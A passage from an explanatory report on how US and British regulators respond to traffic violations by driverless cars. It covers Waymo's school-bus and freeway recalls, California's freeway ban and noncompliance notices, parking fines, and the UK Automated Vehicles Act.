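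The NTSB has not yet said why the agent answered "No". The image may have been poor, or the agent may have rushed or misunderstood what counts as an active signal. Cruise's remote staff had sometimes been too cautious, but here more caution would have caused little delay. Without an answer, the car would only have had to wait for the bus to leave, and school buses rarely stand at a stop for long. Waymo could have designed its software to keep waiting whenever the cameras might be showing a stop arm, or to require a second opinion before passing, although this would have caused some unnecessary delays behind parked buses.

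Waymo seems to have considered the argument that a robotaxi that occasionally passes a school bus illegally may still be safer than a human driver, if people do it often. The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street support that argument, and Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often people make such passes before deciding on the recall. But the pass is still illegal, and no one defends the five drivers. With a rolling stop, a developer can at least claim to be following a custom that most people accept.

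### Most of the incidents came after the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation after almost 13 months and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked and can lead to a new or wider recall. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The agency wants to know whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

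That could be true even if the update helped. About three months of the school year came before that date, compared with up to nine months after it. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before and 30 after, the monthly rate would have halved, and the rate per car would have fallen further because the fleet was growing. The Austin district counted 19 passes by November and only four more by late January, which is consistent with the update having helped.

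Waymo's defence weakens the favourable reading, though. The company told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped in March, most of NHTSA's total must have happened in about four winter months. The November update then can't have achieved much across the fleet, and the improvement would be due to something Waymo did later. But citations are only a rough guide to incidents, because illegally passing a school bus leads to a ticket only if a camera or an officer records it and someone follows it up.

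Outsiders can't settle this because NHTSA treated the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny found from the agency's filing. The agency has not found that the remedy failed. Even halving the rate might not satisfy it, because a manufacturer has to remedy a defect, and it isn't clear that a car has been remedied if it still drives past children half as often as before.

### Past the ramp-closure signs

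Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, the same month it updated its cars for school buses. A spokesperson told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the company had already been driving on California freeways for years. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway service.

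The following month Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, all or nearly all of its fleet, after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It knew of more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The cars could enter work zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). At 55 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard still needs about 55 metres to stop, and people in work zones are often on foot.

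Waymo returned to the freeways of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July with new software. The update improved how the cars recognise such scenes and how they plan routes, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). A car can avoid a closed ramp by planning a route around it, if Waymo has learned of the closure in time, or by recognising the signs and cones when it gets there. Road crews often close ramps for a single night, so Waymo will sometimes learn of a closure too late, and the car must then recognise it on arrival.

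All this suggests that the cars failed to perceive the closures. Driving into a trench doesn't shorten a trip, and a network that imitates people would have had few examples to copy, because most drivers turn away when they see that a ramp is closed.

The new software did not end the problem. Waymos were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three were probably the cars that entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Three cars making the same mistake in one place is another sign of a failure.

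Waymo said none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury. By the rule of thumb applied to Tesla's rolling stops, 11 incidents without a collision are compatible with a true collision risk of roughly one in four per incident. The true risk is probably far lower, given how well the cars generally avoid hitting things, but 11 incidents are too few to provide much evidence of that.

### The car that tried to pass the highway patrol

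A day later, on 10 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. A bystander's video, which Maxwell described the next day, shows the robotaxi speeding past other traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol vehicle, and then apparently trying to pass. At one point it put on its turn signal. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the shoulder too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. Potter dates this incident to 6 November and the one in Burlingame to 5 November, but the dates in Waymo's recall and Maxwell's report fit each other better.

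This violation comes closest to looking deliberate of any in this period. The car signaled before changing lanes, so its software had almost certainly detected the patrol vehicles and was treating them as slow traffic to overtake. Overtaking slow traffic is normal and usually lawful, and a more assertive car might do it sooner. The software seems not to have recognized what the officers were doing, which a human driver would gather from the flashing lights, the weaving, and every other driver hanging back.

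The software therefore most likely misinterpreted the situation and applied an ordinary overtaking routine where it did not belong. That routine, whether written by Waymo's engineers or learned by a network from human drivers, would not have been intended for a traffic break. The car's use of the shoulder is harder to explain, because drivers are not normally allowed to overtake there. The car may have been trying to get out of the officers' way, as other Waymos had tried to do with school buses. Waymo has not released the logs that would show what the car was planning.

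On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. As at the school buses, the cars stopped correctly but moved again too soon. A person remembers an officer's raised palm when a truck passes between them, but the software may have dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view.

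### The order of 11 November

On 11 November California's DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of its "recurring incursions" into work zones with people and equipment in them, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The traffic break was also a factor. Groveman noted that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May.

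The department announced the order in statements to reporters and does not appear to have published its text, so the legal basis is uncertain. It most likely used its power to restrict a permit under its April 2026 rules. It did not have that power in 2023, when it first asked Cruise to reduce its fleet and then suspended the company's permits. Suspension would have been drastic for Waymo, the only company with a deployment permit according to a California State Assembly paper. Under the new rules, the department could remove the cars from the roads where the problems occurred and leave the rest of the service running.

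Waymo complied, and on 17 November it said that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that this stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, the only places that had them. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

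Two days after announcing the pause, Waymo filed a recall for closed freeway lanes alongside the one for hand signals. Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, before filing the recall. It had no fix for the closed lanes, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The ban appears to still be in force as of early December 2026. Before lifting it, the DMV wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. It has set no timetable for the review.

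### A recall and a permit order compared

The DMV acted within two days of the incident near Burlingame. The federal process over school buses took almost eight weeks from the opening of the investigation to the recall. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo had finished the update 23 days before filing the recall. NHTSA's investigation may well have sped up the update, but Waymo's engineers were already looking into the rising number of passes in October and might have produced the same fix anyway.

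The DMV was a little slower than it seemed, though. It had known about the construction zones since May, nearly six months earlier, and eight incidents had occurred that autumn before the three cars drove onto Highway 101. The department can issue a permit order quickly once it decides to, but here it first gave Waymo time to solve the problem.

The two powers differ more in what happens while the cause is still unknown. In a recall, the company proposes the remedy and the cars usually keep driving. If the remedy falls short, NHTSA has to gather evidence and open a query, which took almost a year in the school bus case. Under the DMV's order, the cars stay off the freeway until Waymo proves they should be allowed back, so Waymo loses business with every week of delay. A 13-mile trip takes 13 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph and 39 minutes on city streets at an average of 20 mph. A $300 ticket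 from the Austin school district has no comparable effect. The district had no permit to restrict, so when it asked Waymo to stay away at school times, the company could refuse.

The federal process, however, produced a public explanation. Because Waymo had to file a recall report, anyone can read how a feature for making way for buses led cars to drive past them, and other developers can check their own software for the same conflict. In its order, the DMV told the public only that a hazard existed. The DMV also has no authority outside its state, so Waymo could in principle have kept driving on freeways in Phoenix. The recall of 19 November turned Waymo's voluntary pause into a formal nationwide commitment. If the cars return with an inadequate fix, NHTSA can open a query, as it did over the school buses.

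Waymo's crash record is strong, but the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it is a poor guide to safety in a freeway work zone at night. It is therefore weak support for an objection Waymo's supporters might raise, that the ban makes people less safe by sending some of them back to human drivers. The ban also does not affect Waymo's street service, where the evidence in the company's favour is much better.

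Neither agency accused Waymo of wanting its cars to pass school buses or enter work zones, but neither excused the violations because they were unintended. The agencies responded most strongly when violations recurred after a supposed fix. NHTSA had already warned every developer in July about driverless cars at emergency scenes, so Waymo should have expected its cars to encounter flashing lights on a freeway.

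Whether a violation was intentional affected how easily the company could fix it. Tesla had written its rolling stop as a feature, so it could remove it. Waymo had not programmed its cars to drive into work zones, so it had to teach them to recognise closures that can look different every night. After one recall and two months of work, the cars still failed 11 times in 40 days. A regulator that wants to stop this kind of violation at once has to keep the cars away from the places where it happens.

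## Who gets the ticket when nobody is driving

Early on Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, a small city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car pulled over when they stopped it and connected them to a Waymo employee, according to KTNV. They did not write a ticket, and the department joked online that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". Newsday (2025) reported that the department's Facebook post drew more than 500 comments and that many people were outraged that the company had escaped a ticket.

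The officers reported the "glitch" to Waymo and hoped the company would reprogram its cars. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained that police can leave a parking ticket on an empty car, but can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, one committed while the car is being driven. Waymo therefore paid no fine for the U-turn.

### Laws addressed to a driver

In California, a ticket for a moving violation is a charge against a person. The driver signs a promise to appear in court, and a conviction usually adds points to the driver's licence. Software has no licence, and DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that existing citations "must be issued to a licensed person".

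Parking tickets avoid the problem because they are civil penalties that the vehicle's registered owner has to pay, whoever parked it. Fines from San Francisco's speed cameras, which began in August 2025, also go to the owner. So California could already penalise an owner without finding a driver, but it had not extended this approach to violations that a police officer sees.

The state's Vehicle Code defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as the person who causes the automated system to engage. For a robotaxi, that could mean the passenger who taps "start ride" or the company that sent the car out. Fining the passenger would be absurd, and the police and the DMV evidently did not think the definition let them ticket the company.

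### What a notice of noncompliance does

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to close the gap. Philip Ting of San Francisco, who wrote the bill, said it "would treat driverless cars as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025). The law does less than that. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which several headlines called tickets, but the notices carry no fine and add no points to anyone's licence.

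California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how officers deliver a notice. If the San Bruno stop happened today, the officer could tell Waymo's remote worker that a notice was coming, then leave it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. If Waymo sent someone to the scene, the officer could hand it to that person instead. An officer who saw the U-turn but did not stop the car would send the notice to an address the company has provided for these notices.

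The notice lists the car's licence plate, the alleged violation, and the date, time and place. It must also confirm that the automated system was engaged, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). People sometimes drive these cars, for example to retrieve a stuck one, and police can give those drivers an ordinary ticket.

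The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer can shorten this to 24 hours by requesting priority review if the car's driving reasonably seemed to put others at risk of injury. Driving past a school bus as children got off would almost certainly qualify, but a U-turn on an empty road probably would not. A company that misses the deadline risks losing its permit or having it restricted.

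The DMV can then ask for video of the stop and for records of the car's speed, its distance from anything in its path, and the steering and braking commands. This is more evidence than a traffic court normally gets. Those records would show that the car turned, but not necessarily whether its software had detected the "no U-turn" sign. To find that out, the DMV would need the kind of data that NHTSA demanded from Tesla.

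After its review, the DMV decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, Groveman said. For repeated or severe cases, the DMV has promised "incremental enforcement actions" that can end in revocation, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The rules don't specify how many notices would lead to any of these steps.

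The procedure also relies on the company to report its own violations. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the California State Assembly paper found it unclear how they could check that the company had submitted it. A notice left in an empty car may also go unread for a while. Maxwell reported that on 10 November 2026 a Waymo drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. If a notice can sit in a car like that, the 72 hours may not start until an employee finds it. The state could solve both problems by having officers send a copy straight to the DMV.

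### Five months without a count

As of early December 2026, the California DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued, what they were for or what came of them. It should have the figures because, according to a DMV news release, companies must report the notices to it.

Without a count of notices, nobody outside the department can tell whether the system works. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the cars rarely break the law or that officers don't bother with a form that leads to no fine. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it did not say whether any notice had contributed to the decision.

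Stalled Waymos caused a massive backup during San Francisco's Fourth of July festivities, three days after the notices became available. Within weeks, Mayor Daniel Lurie, dissatisfied with the new rules, wrote to the state transportation secretary to ask for tighter regulation, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*.

### Arizona, Texas, Georgia and Tennessee

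A 2018 executive order in Arizona made clear that the company testing or operating a self-driving car could receive the ticket. State law now treats the automated driving system as the driver when police judge whether a car has obeyed traffic law. Yet when a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven on the wrong side of the road in June 2024, the police record noted that the officer was unable to cite a computer. Officers need a practical way to apply the law for it to help much.

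Texas has a similar law and a similar problem. A 2017 statute makes the owner of an automated driving system its operator under traffic law. An officer in Austin can ticket a human driver in a few minutes, but to cite a driverless car the officer has to swear an affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the municipal court, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). The court must then work out which representative of the company to summon, and it has few ways to make a corporation comply with its orders. By June 2026, Austin police had issued six citations to driverless cars for moving violations.

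The school-bus cases in Austin produced more tickets than that, because cameras on the buses recorded the violations and no officer had to stop a car or swear an affidavit. Texas now requires driverless-car companies to have state authorisation, which it could presumably withdraw, but the new rules don't cover citations.

Georgia's law is less clear. It lets a car run without a human driver, and anyone who causes such a car to travel with its automated system engaged counts as an operator. The law does not name the company or the software as the driver, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Drew Ashby, a lawyer who represents people injured in crashes, argued in the article that Waymo is the driver and that police could ticket it. But a traffic citation in Georgia is a minor criminal charge, and Ashby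 doubted that prosecutors would want to take on such a complicated case.

Atlanta's police don't ticket cars that have no human operator. Their written procedure, which took effect in May 2025, tells officers that the court system "is currently unable to process traffic citations" for these cars, WSB-TV (2025) reported. An officer who sees a violation has to write a report on what happened and which law the car broke. The instruction was still in force the following February, according to Axios (2026). Chris Timmons, a lawyer, told WSB-TV that there were "two sets of rules", one for people and one for robots. Police knew of fewer than a dozen incidents at the time.

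Waymo can be fined in Atlanta, although some people have concluded that it can't. Police there review school-bus violations and mailed the company six notices for passing the city's school buses, each with a $1,000 fine. No one had to identify a driver for those notices. As in Texas, the obstacle is the procedure for violations that an officer sees.

Tennessee removed that obstacle in 2026 with a law that lets police mail a citation to the registered owner of a driverless car within 20 business days of the violation, according to NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law*. Waymo said it was "proud to work with" Nashville on the bill. The company has good reason to accept ordinary tickets if it wants the public to see its cars as ordinary traffic. It may also have calculated that it could easily afford them, and San Francisco's parking records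 suggest that it can.

### 8,309 parking tickets

Parking is the best available test of whether fines change how a robotaxi company behaves, because cities could fine Waymo for it all along. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to city transport agency data obtained by Gazetteer SF for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The 8,309 tickets since January 2025 came to $957,008 in fines, or about $115 each.

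Waymo's parking tickets seem to have grown faster than its fleet. The daily number rose by 80 percent, from about 11 in 2025 to 21 in 2026. The company's San Francisco Bay Area fleet grew by roughly half, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The comparison is rough because some of those cars work outside the city, but it gives no sign that the fines were improving how each car parked.

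The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses. Other common violations included double parking, obstructing traffic and blocking bike lanes. Three places accounted for 15 percent of all tickets, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). One address near Fisherman's Wharf, 85 North Point Street, had 577 tickets, slightly more than one a day.

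This cluster more likely reflects a choice built into the software than a plain failure like the one in Joppa, where several Teslas ran the red light. Robotaxis typically stop in a restricted zone when the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination, according to The Washington Times (2025). A weighted penalty produces this kind of trade-off when it penalises an illegal stop less than a long walk. Whatever the original cause at North Point Street, Waymo can see from hundreds of tickets where the problem is, and it could change its map to stop its cars from using that kerb.

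Waymo says that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city's programme for fleets, and keeps trying to improve. Herger (2026) defends the company in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, arguing that "illegal parking" is a misleading name for a brief stop to let a passenger out, and that San Francisco gives too much kerb space to private cars that sit unused most of the time. The criticism of the city's kerb allocation is fair, and taxi and Uber drivers face the same shortage, but a car stopped in a bike lane still endangers cyclists who have to swerve around it.

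The harm has mostly been modest. In 2024, Waymo's cars delayed San Francisco's transit service by a total of a little over two hours through illegal parking and collisions with transit vehicles. Some individual stops were worse, such as one in January 2025, when Austin police had a Waymo towed after it partly blocked an active railway crossing, according to CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*.

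It is unclear how many parking tickets Waymo has received in Austin. City records obtained by the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by CarScoops, show 83 tickets totalling $9,325, while those obtained by Axios show only 20. The periods covered differ by too little to explain the gap. On either count, Waymo's tickets are a tiny share of the roughly 210,000 the city issues each year.

### Is a ticket just a cost of doing business?

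The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the fines are too small to matter. "The amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo," he said, as Electrek reported.

The arithmetic supports Koopman. In 2026, Waymo was getting 21 parking tickets a day in San Francisco at $115 each, or about $2,400 a day. That is about $2 a day for each of its 1,200 Bay Area cars. Nationally, its nearly 4,000 cars were giving about 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. If the Bay Area cars were equally busy, parking fines came to about 11 cents a ride, too little for a passenger to notice in the fare.

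Deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a Waymo can let its passenger out in a bus zone or spend two minutes driving to a legal space, and parking officers catch one in every hundred illegal stops. With a $115 ticket, the expected fine is $1.15 per stop. If two minutes of the car's time are worth more than that, stopping illegally is cheaper. To raise the expected fine to $10, the city would have to charge $1,000 per ticket or catch almost nine times as many stops.

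Human drivers face the same odds, but few of them calculate the expected fine per stop, and many dislike getting a ticket for reasons largely unrelated to money. A company can calculate it from thousands of stops and use the result to set the penalty its software assigns to an illegal stop. There is no evidence that Waymo has done this, but the records look much as they would if it had, with the same kerbs appearing repeatedly and the company paying each time.

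Fines are useful because a city can issue them quickly, without proving that the software is defective, and each one leaves a public record. Because of the 8,309 tickets, people can describe Waymo's parking in detail, but nobody outside the DMV can do the same for its moving violations. Even a $50 fine on each notice of noncompliance would help the public track those violations if a court or city had to record the payment.

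Legislators could also make fines large enough to matter to companies. Finland bases fines for serious speeding on the driver's income, and a state could similarly base a company's fines on its revenue. But police could then impose very large penalties based on one officer's view of one manoeuvre. Companies would also contest every ticket, and Austin's court already struggles with six tickets.

### Points for a fleet

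A human driver who keeps breaking the law eventually loses their licence, even if they can easily pay the fines. The California DMV can suspend a driver's licence for four points within a year, and running a stop sign adds one. A state could give points to a robotaxi company too, but it would have to decide what counts as the driver.

Counting points against each car would achieve little, because every car runs much the same software. If one Waymo reached four points, the company could park it and send out another that drives the same way.

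If the state counted the whole fleet as one driver, the limit of four would be far too strict, because no driver, human or automated, could keep a clean enough record over the distance a fleet covers. Waymo's cars drove 100.6 million miles in the first half of 2026, so together they covered an average American's yearly 13,500 miles about every 35 minutes.

Adjusting the limit for mileage makes it far too loose. Four points per 13,500 miles would allow Waymo nearly 30,000 points in six months. The limit for people is generous per mile because police see only a small fraction of what drivers do wrong, and because it is meant to catch the worst drivers. A whole fleet that drove as badly as someone about to lose their licence would be very dangerous.

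A workable scheme would compare the fleet with typical human drivers on the same streets. But ticket counts depend on where police look as well as on how people drive. A white Jaguar covered in sensors is easy to spot, and officers who have read about Waymo may watch it more closely, but an officer who knows that a notice carries no fine may let the car go. The state would need a measure that doesn't depend on police attention, such as how often robotaxis and human drivers run red lights at intersections with fixed cameras.

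### One fault, thousands of violations

Any system that counts violations works poorly for software, because a single mistake can be repeated across a fleet. If a new release made all 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls misread a common sign once a day, and police caught every violation at $300 each, the company would owe more than $1.3 million a day. If police caught one in a thousand, it would owe about $1,350 a day, though the software would be just as dangerous.

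On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly paper. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. A $115 ticket for each stop would have come to about $183,000, almost a fifth of what Waymo paid for parking in a year and a half. But the stops had a common cause, which Waymo has since tried to fix with an update.

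A company could fairly object that it made one mistake and should be fined once. A person who misunderstands a sign gets one ticket and learns from it, while a fleet can break the same rule thousands of times before its engineers see the first report. But each of those stops held up different people. The company also earns fares from every car that runs the software, so it is reasonable for its liability to grow with the fleet. According to Maxwell, Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so a fault shared across the fleet would affect about five times as many cars as it would now.

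Much of the disagreement goes away if the penalty depends on what the company knew. A state could treat all the violations from one fault as a single offence until the company has learned of the fault and had a reasonable time to respond, then count each later violation separately. Waymo would then pay little for the first night of a blackout but far more for North Point Street, where at least 500 of the 577 tickets probably came after it could have known about the fault. The rule would give companies a reason to fix faults quickly, although some might be tempted to look less hard for them.

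### Restricting the permit

Action against a company's permit suits software better than fines do in one respect, because it applies to the whole fleet at once, as a software fault does. It also doesn't require setting a fine large enough to matter to the company. Besides limiting a fleet's size or area, the DMV can now reduce its operating hours or require a person on board in certain conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing it has dealt with the problem.

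By June 2026 the department had used this kind of power against only two companies, Cruise and the Chinese-American developer Pony.ai. In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Tiny rounding errors had caused the software to register its position as lost and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The resulting recall covered three cars.

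Pony.ai lost its permit after a single crash, while San Francisco has fined Waymo thousands of times without affecting its right to operate. The difference is partly justified, because a car that can suddenly stop steering is much more dangerous than one in a bus zone. A regulator will use its permit powers to restrict a service that hundreds of thousands of people use if it sees a serious danger, as the DMV did on the freeways, but it is unlikely to do so over U-turns.

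That leaves small, everyday violations by driverless cars with no real penalty in California. A driver who rolls through an empty stop sign at 3 mph in front of a police officer faces a fine of more than $200 and a point on their licence. If a Waymo did the same, the company would only have to forward a form to the DMV within 72 hours. Repeat violations would be handled the same way until the DMV decided that it had received too many forms.

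## Britain, Germany and the European Union

Before any company had put automated cars into wide service, lawmakers in Britain and Germany asked when such a car might break a traffic rule. The European Union faced a narrower version of the question in 2026, when Tesla sought approval for driver assistance that could exceed the speed limit.

### The Law Commissions' three questions

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, opened a review of driving law with a consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018). The commissions asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police accept, or edge through pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, they called these "sample questions" and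 meant them to raise the broader question of when automated cars should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules.

British drivers may not use the pavement except to reach a property or in an emergency. The best reasons for letting software drive onto it are to avoid a collision and to make room for an ambulance. In announcing the consultation, the Law Commission pointed out that a human driver would mount the pavement in an emergency. The objection is that this moves the danger from the road to people who thought they were safe from it. Keeping traffic moving, such as by squeezing past a lorry on a narrow street, is a much weaker reason because it saves only minutes.

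The Commissions also asked whether it would be acceptable to program a car never to mount the pavement. A car programmed this way might have stayed in front of the San Francisco ladder truck on Roanoke Street even if the pavement beside it was empty. IAM RoadSmart, a road-safety charity, would accept a car mounting the pavement only with a full safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the manoeuvre is safe.

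Under police guidance, officers usually take action on speeding from 10 percent plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a motorway. One argument for letting software use that margin is Dolgov's view that a car should keep up with traffic. Another is that a car should not have to brake hard where the limit drops. A car slowing gently from 40 mph to 30 mph needs about 47 metres, so if it detects the sign later than that, it must brake harder or briefly exceed the new limit. The second argument justifies a few seconds over the limit, but not cruising at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

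Police allow a margin partly because speedometers and cameras are imprecise and people can't hold an exact speed. Software can hold one quite well, so there is little reason to give it either allowance. If every automated car used the whole margin, their speed limit would in effect be 35 mph.

The third question is the hardest, because a car that always stops for people may never get through a crowd leaving a football ground. In 2018 the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball described this as a game of chicken, in which pedestrians have no reason to wait if they know the car will give way. A human driver gets through by creeping forward, and people step aside because they aren't certain the driver will stop. Software could creep forward in the same way and still stop short of anyone who stayed put. But once people learned that it always stopped, they would no longer step aside, so the manoeuvre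 can keep working only if it carries some real chance of hurting somebody.

The Commissions received 178 responses. Most people who answered the third question thought it would never be acceptable for an automated car to edge through pedestrians in a way that could injure someone, according to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019). A few thought that automated cars would struggle to make progress without "some small but credible threat". IAM RoadSmart first wanted proof that the cars could detect people "with 100% safety", which in practice meant opposing the idea, because no sensor can meet that standard.

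The Commissions published their final report in January 2022. They left the details of the three questions to government and regulators instead of listing permitted exceptions. They had consulted on three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents all agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions recommended that ministers set the standard and publish it.

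Only the first of those standards is very relevant to lawbreaking, because a driver can roll through stop signs for decades without causing an accident, and the average driver speeds.

### "An acceptably low risk"

Parliament built on that report in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it as able to travel both safely and legally. The Act treats a car as travelling legally if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". An infraction is, roughly, anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving.

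The Act therefore allows for some infractions by automated cars, but it doesn't specify an acceptable rate. If ministers accepted one infraction per 10,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could commit ten a day. That might be tolerable if all ten were parking infractions but intolerable if the cars had run red lights, so a single rate for every kind of infraction would make little sense.

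A test based on risk works better for accidental errors than for deliberate exceptions. A car that misses one sign in many thousands may well pass. If a car is programmed to match traffic doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, it will commit infractions every day, and its maker would struggle to argue that the risk of infractions is low. Google's speed allowance and Tesla's rolling stop would probably both have failed, the latter because British drivers must also halt at stop signs. Mounting the pavement for an ambulance is different because it would be rare and might be lawful under the existing exception for emergencies.

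Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. This company is the developer or software supplier rather than the owner. A person in the driving seat who may have to take over is a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If nobody on board has that role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on further duties.

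According to the law firm HFW, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car has committed a traffic infraction. It doesn't have to show a pattern or an unreasonable risk, as NHTSA would for a recall. One illegal U-turn would legally be enough, though ministers would be unlikely to take a fleet off the road over it. The company can appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the infraction never happened.

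For smaller matters, the British government can order a company to change its cars' behaviour, order it to make amends to the people affected, or fine it. California has nothing comparable between a notice of noncompliance and a restricted permit. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. Cruise's incomplete accounts of its 2023 crash might well have been a test case for this offence.

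None of these penalties has been tested in practice, because the government does not expect to finish the full system until late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). That will be nine years after the Commissions asked their questions.

### The draft safety principles

Ministers must also issue a Statement of Safety Principles to guide them in deciding whether a car can drive itself safely. Lightwood (2026) presented a draft to Parliament on 17 June 2026 in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

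The first of the draft's ten principles is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users. The draft names speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, and includes no exceptions, so it would not permit the speeding that the Commissions asked about.

The rule on mounting the pavement is less absolute. Under the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, and should "avoid mounting the kerb", which is weaker than a ban. Edging through pedestrians when there is a real threat of injuring them would be hard to reconcile with another of the principles, that cars should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk. But ministers only have to pay "particular regard" to the principles, so they could authorise a car that departs from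 one of them in rare cases.

The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it, several because they wanted a more ambitious standard. One respondent to a later call for evidence said that a higher standard could make cars so cautious that the people around them drove more aggressively.

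The department chose a standard based on behaviours that examiners can test before the government allows the cars on the road, rather than a numerical target such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Automated cars have driven too little in Britain to prove that they meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The chosen standard also makes obeying traffic law a requirement in itself, so a company could not excuse habitual speeding by pointing to a low crash rate.

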